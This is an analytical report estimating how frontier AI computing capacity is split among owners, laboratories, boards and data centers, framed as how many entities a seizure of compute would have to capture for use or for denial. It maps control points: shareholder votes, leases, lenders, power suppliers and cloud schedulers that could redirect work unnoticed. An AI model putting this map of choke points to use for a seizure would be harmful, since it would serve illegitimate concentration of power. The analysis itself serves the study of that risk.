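# How many companies and data centers a seizure of frontier AI computing would have to capture

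## What is frontier compute, and what would seizing it mean?

Frontier compute is the installed and powered artificial intelligence (AI) chips that companies use to develop and run the most capable AI models. "Compute" means computing power. A few large companies own most of these chips and keep many of them in very large data centers. Seizing frontier compute would mean taking control of the chips against the will of whoever controls them, through force, legal order, ownership or pressure.

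The possible seizure of frontier compute interests people who study how someone might use AI to gain or entrench political power. Someone seeking that power could want the chips either to control the strongest AI systems or to keep anyone else from having them. How much they would have to seize depends on their goal and on how many companies and data centers the capacity is spread across.

Compute is easier to control than the other inputs to AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on how governments could regulate AI through its hardware, gives four reasons. Large-scale AI work needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect it. Chips are physical objects, so whoever holds them can keep others from using them. Anyone with access can measure and report computing power. And a handful of firms dominate several steps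 in making the chips. Anyone who seized the chips would also gain the power to exclude others. The paper's point about concentration applies to the firms that design and manufacture chips, not to the owners of finished ones.

### Chips, data centers and training runs

An AI chip is a processor specialized for doing huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The best-known families are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Epoch AI, a research organization that compiles much of the public data on AI hardware, reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that Nvidia's H100 had a release price of $34,000 in 2022 and that an AI chip running at full capacity uses roughly a kilowatt of electricity,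 about as much as a microwave oven.

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights. During a training run, which lasts weeks or months, chips repeatedly adjust the weights until the model performs well on its training data. Running the finished model for users is called inference. Developers also need chips for research. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* describes the run that produces a named model as only the last step in a long and expensive process of exploration. Someone who captured just enough chips for one such run would therefore have few left for the experiments developers use to decide what to run.

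Developers need many chips at once because a single chip would take thousands of years to train a frontier model. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took around 500 trillion trillion operations. The AI processor in a 2024 iPad Pro performs about 38 trillion operations per second and would need some 400,000 years to do that many. An H100 is about fifty times faster, at just under 2,000 trillion operations per second, and would still need about 8,000 years. If the work were split evenly among 100,000 H100s, it would take about a month with every chip running at top speed throughout. Real chips fall short of that speed, so a real run takes longer or needs more chips. Inference also requires many chips, because a popular model has to answer many people at once.

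Chips that share a task have to exchange data quickly, so operators pack them close together in cabinets called racks. One standard Nvidia rack is a little over two meters tall and holds 72 Blackwell chips. Its processors use more than 100 kilowatts, compared with roughly 10 for a rack in an ordinary data center. Air carries away that much heat poorly, so modern AI data centers pump liquid coolant through metal plates fixed to the equipment. An AI data center is essentially a group of buildings full of these racks, with the power supply and cooling equipment to keep them running.

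### The H100-equivalent

A raw count of chips is a poor measure of capacity because chips differ so much in speed. Epoch AI converts them all into H100-equivalents, or H100e. It takes the peak number of 8-bit operations that a chip can perform per second, divides it by the same figure for the H100, and multiplies by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center estimates sets the H100's figure at 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second:

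H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of one chip ÷ 1.979 × 10^15)

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates of which companies hold the world's AI chips, counts one million of Google's TPUv7s as 2.3 million H100e, because each performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100. According to *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025), about 1.5 of Amazon's Trainium2s match one H100, so a million Trainium2s amount to about 670,000 H100e. Two companies with a million chips each could therefore differ in capacity by a factor of more than three.

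"8-bit" means that a chip stores each number in eight binary digits. Using eight digits rather than sixteen makes calculations less exact but roughly twice as fast, and AI developers have found that many of their calculations tolerate the loss of precision. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases its measure on the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and on 8-bit numbers because the major laboratories now use them widely for both training and inference.

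The same source calls the unit "an imperfect proxy based on specifications on paper". A chip's speed on a given task also depends on its memory and on how fast it can exchange data with other chips, and peak 8-bit speed captures neither. The omission matters most for inference. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *AI chips* page included a new index that accounts for both memory and data exchange. By that index, the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. The choice of number format can matter as much. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that if no chips reached China by export or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China, depending on whether the estimate used the 4-bit or the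 8-bit speed of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Electrical power is the other common measure, and it can rank data centers differently than H100e does. In late 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon's data center at New Carlisle, Indiana, had 1,037 megawatts of IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware alone, and that Oracle's at Abilene, Texas, had 824. But Abilene had more compute, about 1,019,000 H100e against New Carlisle's 818,000.

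### Compute and model weights

Seizing chips is different from seizing the models that run on them. Once training ends, a model's weights are a file that can exist in many copies. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* says that chips are physical, so people can be excluded from using them, whereas it is much harder to restrict access to data, algorithms or trained models.

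Someone who held a large data center but no frontier weights would have to train a new model with whatever staff and expertise they could find, or use weights that a developer had already published. Copying the weights without getting chips would not let them serve the model to many users or train its successor. Weights also make it harder to keep AI from rivals, because a rival that loses most of its chips but keeps a copy of its model can still run it at a smaller scale on whatever hardware remains, even if it can no longer train a new one.

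### Seizure for use and seizure for denial

Seizure for use means capturing enough compute, in working order, to train and run frontier models oneself. Seizure for denial means taking or shutting down so much compute that no rival has enough left to train or run them, and it can succeed even if the captured chips never run again.

An example shows how much the two can differ. Suppose that ten companies own all the world's AI chips, which total 100 units of capacity, and that training and running a frontier model takes at least 10 units.

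| Owner | Capacity | Captured, if the seizer takes owners in this order | Left with everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| C | 15 | 65 | 35 |
| D | 10 | 75 | 25 |
| E | 8 | 83 | 17 |
| F | 6 | 89 | 11 |
| G | 4 | 93 | 7 |
| H | 3 | 96 | 4 |
| I | 2 | 98 | 2 |
| J | 2 | 100 | 0 |

A seizer who wants to use the chips to build a frontier model has to capture only one company, which could be A, B, C or D. The number needed to stop everyone else from building one depends on whether the remaining companies could pool their chips. If they could, the seizer has to capture seven, because after six captures the rest would still have 11 units between them, which is enough for a frontier model. If distance, law or mistrust made pooling impossible, capturing A, B, C and D would be enough, because no other company could build one alone.

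The number of owners that must be seized also depends on the threshold. If a frontier model took 40 units instead of 10, use would require two owners (A and B, with 50) and denial three, because the other seven would have only 35 left. At 60 units, use would require three owners and denial only two. Denial is harder than use when a frontier model needs a small part of the world's capacity, and easier when it needs most of it. The world now looks much more like the low-threshold case. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put global AI computing power at around 20 million H100e in May 2026, many times what a single training run has used.

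These figures are based on the minimum count, the smallest number of owners or sites that together hold a given share of capacity. To find it, one ranks the holders from largest to smallest and adds up their capacity until the total reaches that share. If a frontier model needs T out of 100 units of capacity, the minimum count for use is the number of holders needed to reach T, and the minimum count for denial with pooling is the number needed to exceed 100 − T.

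A real seizure could require more captures than the minimum count, which assumes that the seizer knows who the largest holders are, takes them first, and gets everything each of them has. In the example, a seizer who failed to capture A would have to capture more of the others. The count also doesn't measure difficulty, since one well-defended company could be harder to take than five poorly defended ones.

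### Owners, users and sites

The example counted owners, but the same capacity gives different totals depending on whether one counts owners, users or sites.

Epoch AI assigns chip ownership without strict legal or financial tests because it wants to know who controls the compute. Outside investors or a data center developer may own part of what it lists under a technology company's name.

A user is the company whose work runs on the chips, and it often rents them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, mostly run on capacity owned by cloud companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. A table of chip owners would list those chips under the cloud companies. Some companies also rent chips to their rivals. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that SpaceX, which has absorbed xAI, rents some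 of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. An AI laboratory inside a large company may not be able to use all of its parent's chips. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, cannot use the many chips that Google rents to other firms or those that Google uses for its own products.

A site is one AI data center. Epoch AI counts buildings as a single site if they are close together (usually less than 10 kilometers apart), share a hardware owner or facility operator, and run hardware specialized for AI. The buildings need not be networked together, so one site is not always one machine. A site's location also doesn't show who uses it, because customers access many of these systems remotely through cloud services, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

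A count of owners would list Abilene under Oracle, while a count of users would list it under OpenAI. New Carlisle's owner is Amazon and its user is Anthropic. Because a large owner has many sites, capturing a given share of capacity normally requires fewer owners than sites. The counts also rely on different evidence. Sales figures and company disclosures show roughly who bought the chips, and satellite images and building permits show where the large data centers are, but the contracts that determine who uses a particular site are often secret.

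Much of the capacity in these counts does not serve frontier models. Google and Meta, for instance, use AI chips to choose which advertisements and posts people see. Those chips matter little to someone who wants to capture a working frontier laboratory, but they matter more to someone who wants to deny others frontier computing, because their owners might use them for training once other capacity was gone.

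## How many companies and boards own most AI chips?

Five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. They were Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone had the equivalent of around 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world total. Google's own TPUs accounted for almost 4 million of those H100 equivalents. The other four companies bought most of their compute from Nvidia.

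The table combines Epoch AI's estimates for the largest owners with its figures for two smaller ones, CoreWeave and xAI. Each share is the owner's total divided by 20 million H100e, the approximate world total at the end of 2025.

| Owner | Millions of H100e | Share of world total | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 25% |
| Microsoft | just under 3.5 | 17% | 42% |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 54.5% |
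| Meta | 2.3 | 11.5% | 66% |
| Oracle | just over 1 | 5% | 71% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 | 4% | 75% |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 0.55 | 3% | 78% |
| All Chinese companies | just over 1 | 5% | 83% |
| Everyone else | about 3.4 | 17% | 100% |

These are the latest complete figures. Epoch AI left out the first quarter of 2026 because the data were not yet final. In a newsletter about the same data set, it put the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60 percent.

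### How Epoch AI estimates the shares

No owner publishes a full list of its AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer has sold and then divides them among the buyers. The sales estimates come mainly from the designer's revenue and the average price of a chip. Nvidia is the hardest case because it has many customers and its chips make up most of the world's AI compute.

Nvidia doesn't name its largest customers, but it tells investors roughly how much they buy as a group, and Epoch AI has collected these statements. For the quarter ending in January 2025, Nvidia said that large cloud providers accounted for about 50 percent of its data center revenue. Epoch AI takes that group to be Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. A year later, the figure was slightly over 50 percent for a group that also included Meta. The five companies' share of Nvidia's latest sales had therefore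 shrunk, though their share of all the chips sold so far was still higher than in early 2024.

Epoch AI relies on outside analysts to split the group's purchases among its members. Bloomberg analysts estimated in January 2025 that Microsoft accounted for 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue, Meta for 9.3, Amazon for 7.5 and Alphabet, Google's parent company, for 5.6. Total revenue includes products such as gaming chips, which Epoch AI assumes these companies don't buy. Data center products made up about 88 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, so Epoch AI divides each company's share by 0.88, which gives Microsoft about 21 percent of data center revenue. The research firm Omdia estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000.

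Most of the analysts' figures describe 2024, and Nvidia shipped almost three times as much compute in 2025, so Epoch AI checked the shares against the companies' reported capital spending on buildings and equipment. If Meta had still bought 11 percent of Nvidia's data center products in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than in 2024, even though AI was driving that spending up. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised Meta's share to about 13 percent.

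Oracle's share was harder to estimate because few analysts cover its chip purchases. Oracle spent about $35 billion over four quarters, around half of what Meta spent in 2025, but it leases its data centers, so most of its money goes to computers. Epoch AI estimated Oracle's share of Nvidia's AI chips at 7 to 8 percent, which would give it just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of 2025. About half of those would have gone to its Abilene site, which is consistent with Epoch AI's separate estimate of about 250,000 H100e there by September.

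A share of revenue is slightly different from a share of chips, because the largest buyers probably pay less per chip. If the hyperscalers account for a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each of their dollars buys more chips than an average dollar by this factor:

(1 − *h* × *d*) ÷ (1 − *d*)

If hyperscalers make up half the market and get a discount of 5 to 10 percent, the factor is between 1.03 and 1.06. Epoch AI raises their chip counts by that factor.

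The other designers have fewer customers. Epoch AI assigns all TPUs sold through 2025 to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon and all of Huawei's AI chips to Chinese companies as a group. For AMD, a smaller American chip designer, it extends Omdia's estimate that Meta bought about half of the units of AMD's main AI chip sold in 2024 and Microsoft about 30 percent. The evidence for AMD is thin, and Epoch AI estimates Meta's 2025 share at 30 to 60 percent.

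Epoch AI uses separate methods to estimate the totals for xAI and CoreWeave. It bases xAI's total on the capacity running at the company's two large data centers near Memphis, Tennessee. CoreWeave told regulators that it had 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2024, up from 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts a year earlier. Dividing the added power by the added chips gives about 1,470 watts per chip, including the equipment around it. CoreWeave reported only megawatts for 2025, so Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from the power, allowing for newer models that use more electricity. Its estimate is 852,000 H100e, with a range of 811,000 to 866,000, including chips that CoreWeave had probably received but not yet installed.

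Epoch AI gets its ranges from Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation thousands of times, each time with random values for the uncertain inputs, such as the number of chips Nvidia sold or the share that went to Microsoft. The median result is Epoch's main estimate, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are the ends of the range. For Google's TPUs, the range is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e.

Even when two companies' estimated ranges overlap, it can be fairly clear which one owns more chips. Epoch AI explains that some of the uncertainty is about how many chips Nvidia sold in total, and a higher total would raise both companies' estimates.

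The five companies' combined purchases from Nvidia are better documented than the split among them. Nvidia reports figures for the group, while the split depends on estimates from a few analysts and on Epoch AI's adjustments. An error that credited Amazon with some of Google's Nvidia chips would change those two companies' figures in the ranking but not the combined 71 percent.

### What the estimate leaves out

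Most of the totals count chips that the designer has delivered, many of which are not yet running. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the hardware to its immediate customer, often a server manufacturer, and assembly, shipping and installation come later. Epoch AI estimates that buyers had received about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if chips take three months to go into operation, or about 12 million if they take six.

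If the delay is similar for every company, it affects the totals much more than the shares. With a three-month delay, Google would have had about 4 million of the 16 million H100e then running, still a quarter. But the table would overstate a company's share of running chips if the company had just received a large delivery. The table also understates xAI relative to the others because xAI's figure covers only chips already running.

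Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e to China in 2024 and 2025 despite American export controls. It assumes that none of these chips came from sales credited to the hyperscalers, CoreWeave or xAI, because most seem to have passed through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies. On that assumption, smuggling moves chips from "everyone else" to Chinese owners and doesn't reduce the share of the five largest companies.

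Epoch AI has no full breakdown of "Everyone else", which is the largest gap in the data. The group includes dozens of neoclouds, research organizations such as the US national laboratories, and companies that buy chips for their own use. It also includes many projects that Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", which foreign governments support but companies mostly own. Sovereign AI projects brought in about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI revenue in 2025. Tesla, one of the few members of known size, reported 120,000 H100e of training capacity in September 2025, or 0.6 percent of the world total.

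Some smaller omissions make Epoch AI's count too low, and others make it too high. Epoch AI does not count the AI chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, although Meta has installed hundreds of thousands of them. It also does not subtract chips that owners have retired, but it expects this to matter little because sales have grown so fast that recent chips make up most of the total.

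### The minimum count of owners

Google, Microsoft and Amazon together had 54.5 percent of the world's AI compute. Google and Microsoft alone had 42 percent, so reaching half takes at least three companies. This remains true across Epoch AI's range for Google's TPUs. At the bottom of the range, the three companies would have about 53 percent of a slightly smaller world total, and at the top, Google and Microsoft alone would still have less than half.

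Five owners barely reach 70 percent. If Google's TPUs were at the bottom of their range, the five hyperscalers would have 69.8 percent, and the count would rise to six. The two-thirds figure from Epoch AI's newsletter would also require a sixth owner, so the evidence doesn't support a more precise count than five or six.

The number of companies needed to reach 90 percent depends on owners whose holdings are mostly unknown. The seven named companies have 78 percent, so the other 12 points must come from Chinese companies and other owners. Epoch AI considers CoreWeave the likely sixth-largest owner. If so, no unnamed company has more than about 4.3 percent, and at least three more companies are needed, for a total of at least ten.

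The true number is probably much higher than ten. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined, so those 15 would average well under 1 percent each. If every remaining owner were the size of Tesla, reaching 90 percent would take 27 companies. It would take more if they were smaller, and the public data are not enough to work out an upper limit.

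| Share of world AI compute | Minimum count of owners |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3 |
| 70% | 5 or 6 |
| 90% | at least 10, probably several dozen |

The ranking may already have changed. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024. For example, Broadcom, the chip company that helps Google design its TPUs and supplies the finished chips, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That was twice as much as in the previous quarter and about half of the TPU capacity Google had at the end of 2025.

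Some of the new TPUs belong to Anthropic, which used to rent nearly all its compute. It ordered $21 billion worth of TPUs from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026. Broadcom's chief executive spoke of one gigawatt of TPU compute for Anthropic in 2026, which Epoch AI converts to roughly 600,000 chips. At 2.3 H100e each, they would come to about 1.4 million H100e, more than Oracle's entire stock at the end of 2025. Anthropic could therefore enter the list of owners near the top, giving a seizer one more large company to consider.

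### A concentration index

Economists often measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the squares. This sum is called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. It is 10,000 when one company has the whole market and close to zero when thousands of companies have tiny shares. Squaring gives larger shares extra weight, so a company with 20 percent adds 400 points, while two companies with 10 percent each together add 200.

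For AI compute, the seven named companies contribute about 1,250 points:

25² + 17² + 12.5² + 11.5² + 5² + 4.3² + 2.8² ≈ 1,250

The index is lowest, at about 1,250, if the remaining 22 percent belongs to many small owners, because they would add almost nothing to it. If CoreWeave is the sixth-largest owner, the index could be at most about 1,340, which would require about five more owners of CoreWeave's size. Without that ranking, a single hidden owner could hold the full 22 percent, and the index would be about 1,730. These bounds assume the named companies' shares are correct, so errors in Google's share could change the index more than the way the remaining 22 percent is divided.

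An index between 1,250 and 1,340 is equivalent to seven or eight companies owning equal shares of the world's AI compute. American antitrust authorities would consider that moderately concentrated, since their 2023 merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Their thresholds are meant for judging whether a merger would harm competition, so they give no direct guidance on seizure.

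The index gives little weight to small owners. The companies outside the top seven had about 4.4 million H100e between them, almost as much as Google, yet they add at most about 90 points to the index, while Google adds 625. That may not matter to someone who wants to use the chips, but there are so many of these owners that they could be the main obstacle for someone who wants to deny compute to everyone else.

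The other measures also leave out information. The 71 percent figure doesn't show how the five companies' shares differ, although Google's is about five times Oracle's. The minimum count shows how many companies it takes to reach a threshold but not by how much they pass it, so it doesn't show that the result for 50 percent is secure while the one for 70 percent is very close.

All three measures also treat each owner as a single holder, but xAI shares ownership of its Colossus 2 data center with outside investors. At Abilene, Oracle is reportedly buying all the computing hardware, while the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own some or all of the site.

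### Who controls the companies

Each company has one board of directors, so three boards oversee half of the world's AI compute and five or six oversee 70 percent. At several of these companies, one or two shareholders have enough votes to elect the whole board. Listed companies disclose such holdings in their annual proxy statements to shareholders.

Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares carry ten and its Class C shares carry none. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the Class B shares, which together gave them just over half of all votes in 2025, though neither had a majority alone. Meta also has shares with ten votes each, and its founder and chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had about 61 percent of the votes in 2025 with about 13 percent of the shares.

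Oracle gives every share one vote, and its founder and chairman, Larry Ellison, owned about 40 percent of the company in 2025. Other shareholders could outvote him, but many never vote, so in practice he comes close to deciding the result. At SpaceX, Elon Musk had a little over 40 percent of the shares and nearly 80 percent of the votes before the company merged with xAI in early 2026. Both figures have since changed because SpaceX issued new shares to xAI's owners, including Musk.

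Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling shareholder. Each company gives one vote per share, and millions of people own the shares directly or through funds. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, had roughly a tenth of the votes in 2025. Microsoft's largest shareholders are fund managers such as Vanguard and BlackRock, which invest on behalf of their clients and each hold less than a tenth of the shares.

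| Company | Share of AI compute, end of 2025 | Largest holders of votes |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | 25% | Page and Brin, just over half together |
| Microsoft | 17% | No controlling shareholder |
| Amazon | 12.5% | No controlling shareholder; Bezos has roughly a tenth |
| Meta | 11.5% | Zuckerberg, about 61% |
| Oracle | 5% | Ellison, about 40% |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 3% | Musk, a large majority before the merger |

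If Musk has kept his majority and Page and Brin vote together, four people control the votes at companies that owned about 39 percent of the world's AI compute. Adding Ellison brings the total to about 44 percent. Counting companies therefore understates how concentrated control is.

Voting control alone does not let a shareholder run the company. A controlling shareholder can replace directors who refuse to cooperate, but directors have a legal duty to the company and all its shareholders, and the other shareholders can sue if the board sacrifices their interests to the controlling shareholder's.

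### What a board can decide alone

Delaware law, which has long governed Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, puts a company's board in charge of its business. Microsoft is a Washington corporation and SpaceX a Texas one, but those states divide power between boards and shareholders in broadly similar ways. A board can appoint or dismiss the chief executive, approve the purchase of chips, borrow money and rent out data centers without asking shareholders. Boards leave most of these decisions to managers.

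Renting can transfer a great deal of compute. According to Epoch AI, xAI agreed in 2026 to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone made up more than half of xAI's compute at the end of 2025. A rental contract normally doesn't require a shareholder vote.

Shareholders elect the directors and must approve most mergers and charter changes, as well as any sale of all or substantially all of the company's assets. What counts as "substantially all" depends on the company. CoreWeave's main business is renting out AI chips, so selling them would almost certainly require a vote. Microsoft could sell one data center without a vote because it would still have the rest of its business.

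Lenders can limit what boards and shareholders do. If a company pledges a data center as collateral, the loan agreement can forbid the company to sell or move the equipment without the lender's consent. If the company fails to pay, the lender may be able to take the equipment.

Lenders may gain influence as the largest owners need more outside money. The five hyperscalers' infrastructure spending was growing by about 70 percent a year and their operating cash flow by about 23 percent, according to an analysis reported in The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*. At those rates, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. All five were still profitable, and all but Oracle had large cash reserves, so smaller owners were more likely to miss a payment.

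Regulators get involved mainly when chips or companies change hands. US antitrust agencies review large acquisitions before they close, a federal committee examines foreign investments that could threaten national security, and exporting advanced chips to China requires a license. A company usually doesn't need a regulator's approval to change what its chips compute if it keeps them in place.

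## Who decides what a data center computes, and who keeps it running?

A chip's owner often has little say in what the chip computes from day to day. At Abilene, for example, OpenAI uses Oracle's chips on a site that belongs at least partly to other companies. Lenders, the electricity supplier and the engineers who run the machines have some control too. No single party could keep the work going without the others, though several could stop it.

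| Party | What it controls | What it can stop or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chip owner | The chips, and usually the software that gives customers access to them | Can cut off a tenant or refuse to renew its contract |
| Tenant | The work that runs on the rented chips | Can stop its work, stop paying or move to another supplier |
| Building owner | The land and building, often with the cooling equipment | Can end the lease if the tenant breaks it |
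| Joint-venture partner | A share of the site | Can block decisions that need every partner's consent |
| Lender | Loans, and a claim on whatever secures them | Can refuse new loans, and may take the equipment after a default |
| Power supplier | Electricity or fuel | Can limit the supply or refuse to expand it |
| Operating staff | Scheduling, monitoring and repairs | Can refuse to work |

Normally, only the chip owner and the tenant can start new work, and they need the others' cooperation. The layers are therefore a bigger obstacle to someone seizing a data center to use it than to someone seizing it to deny its use to others. Running a data center takes chips, power, cooling, software and people at the same time, and losing any one of them can shut it down.

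A party's rights under its contract can also differ from what it is able to do. A cloud company can probably disconnect a tenant within minutes, even if the contract requires months of notice. The tenant could sue, but it might win damages only long after it needed the chips.

The cloud company's software assigns machines to customers, and each customer's scheduler assigns jobs to those machines. Someone with authority over either system can change what a data center computes without touching the hardware, and outsiders may not notice. According to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), Anthropic spent years building software that divides its work among Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and processors from Nvidia and AMD. This makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic, and Anthropic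 warned investors in the prospectus for its planned stock market listing that these companies could put their own computing needs first.

Some chip owners exist only to borrow money and hold the chips. In October 2026 Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic, in a deal worth $63 billion, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. If Anthropic fails to pay and the equipment sells for less than 72.5 percent of the amount still owed, Broadcom will cover the difference. The lenders have little reason to care what the chips compute as long as Anthropic pays the rent, but a seizer who took over Anthropic and stopped paying would soon have to deal with them.

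The building can have yet another owner. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, lists among Anthropic's commitments a twenty-year lease with TeraWulf, a data center company, for about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky. Anthropic is also starting a program, Anthropic Direct, in which partners will provide the land, power and buildings and manage the data centers, and Anthropic will lease the capacity.

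At Hyperion, a very large site in Louisiana, Meta rents from a joint venture that it partly owns. Under the deal Meta announced in October 2025, funds managed by Blue Owl own 80 percent of the venture and Meta owns 20 percent. The partners pay about $27 billion for the buildings and the power, cooling and network infrastructure, but not for the chips. Meta's first lease runs for only four years. To reassure the investors, Meta promised them a capped payment if it leaves during the first 16 years and the site has lost too much value. Someone who took over Meta would get the chips, the lease and the engineers, but most of the landlord's rights would stay with Blue Owl's funds.

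### How much compute the laboratories use

Epoch AI estimates how much compute five leading laboratories had for research, training and inference in December 2025, whoever owned the chips.

| Laboratory | Millions of H100e | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
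| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

The evidence is best for OpenAI and SpaceXAI. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into chips by assuming that OpenAI's mix of Nvidia models matched Nvidia's sales. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the main estimate. SpaceXAI's figure comes mostly from its two Colossus sites, for which the company has published chip counts. The documentation's figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000, is slightly higher than the table's because more of Colossus 2 may already have been running.

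The figure for Anthropic depends on an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an interest in making its competitor look small. Epoch AI allows for a larger error and multiplies the power by about 865 H100e per megawatt, which is low because Amazon's Trainium2 chips deliver less computing per megawatt than Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Some independent evidence supports the result, since Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, alone had about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025.

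For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI has to estimate how Google divides its chips. It starts with 3.42 million H100e in operation. Google's chief financial officer said that about half of the company's AI compute went to its cloud business, which serves outside customers but also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind accounts for 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half:

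3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.57 million H100e

The 35 and 57 percent figures are largely guesses, which is why DeepMind's range is so wide. Meta's figure also depends largely on a guess, Epoch AI's assumption that about half of Meta's 1.72 million operating H100e went to its AI laboratory. Epoch AI then adds a small amount of rented compute.

Together, the five laboratories probably used less than half of the world's operating compute, though the margin is small if installation is slow. If new chips take three months to install, the laboratories used about 6.1 million of the 16 million H100e in operation, or 38 percent. A six-month delay lowers the world total to 12 million and also means that Google and Meta had fewer chips running. Using the lower end of Epoch AI's range for Google's and Meta's operating chips, the five laboratories used about 5.6 million H100e, or 47 percent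 of the world total. Without that adjustment, their share would be 51 percent.

Much of the rest goes to advertising, recommendation systems and the cloud companies' other customers. Epoch AI also mentions smaller developers of language models, companies that run models with published weights, and AI for robotics, biology, images and sound.

Google's managers could move some of the company's internal compute to DeepMind without breaking a contract with any cloud customer. On Epoch AI's assumptions, Google used about 0.7 million H100e for internal work unrelated to DeepMind. Giving all of it to DeepMind would increase the laboratory's compute by nearly half but would degrade services such as search and advertising. Someone who controlled Google could make the same choice, so a laboratory's present use understates what its parent company could give it.

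The laboratories' share may rise because OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the rest of the industry. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total about tripled that year. In a simple illustration, Epoch AI supposes that the two companies start with 20 percent of the world's compute and that both growth rates continue. After *t* years, their share would be:

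20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

It would double to 40 percent in about two and a half years and reach 80 percent in about five. Spending in 2026 is consistent with the early part of this path. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times as much as in 2025. Forlini reports that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion in the second quarter, compared with a reported $6.8 billion in all of 2025.

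The two companies can't grow faster than the industry forever. Once they use most of the compute that others are willing to rent out, their growth depends on how fast chipmakers and builders can add more. They also need enough revenue or outside investment to pay for it. If their share of the industry's compute rises, capturing any large cloud company will disrupt more frontier work than it would have in 2025.

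### Colossus 1: one owner and one tenant

SpaceXAI began turning a former Electrolux factory in Memphis into Colossus 1 in April 2024 and had 100,000 chips running there by early September. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, which puts the cost at $12.9 billion, the site now has the equivalent of about 276,000 H100 chips and 340 megawatts of IT power. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of it. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* described the capacity as a way to serve subscribers to Claude, its AI model.

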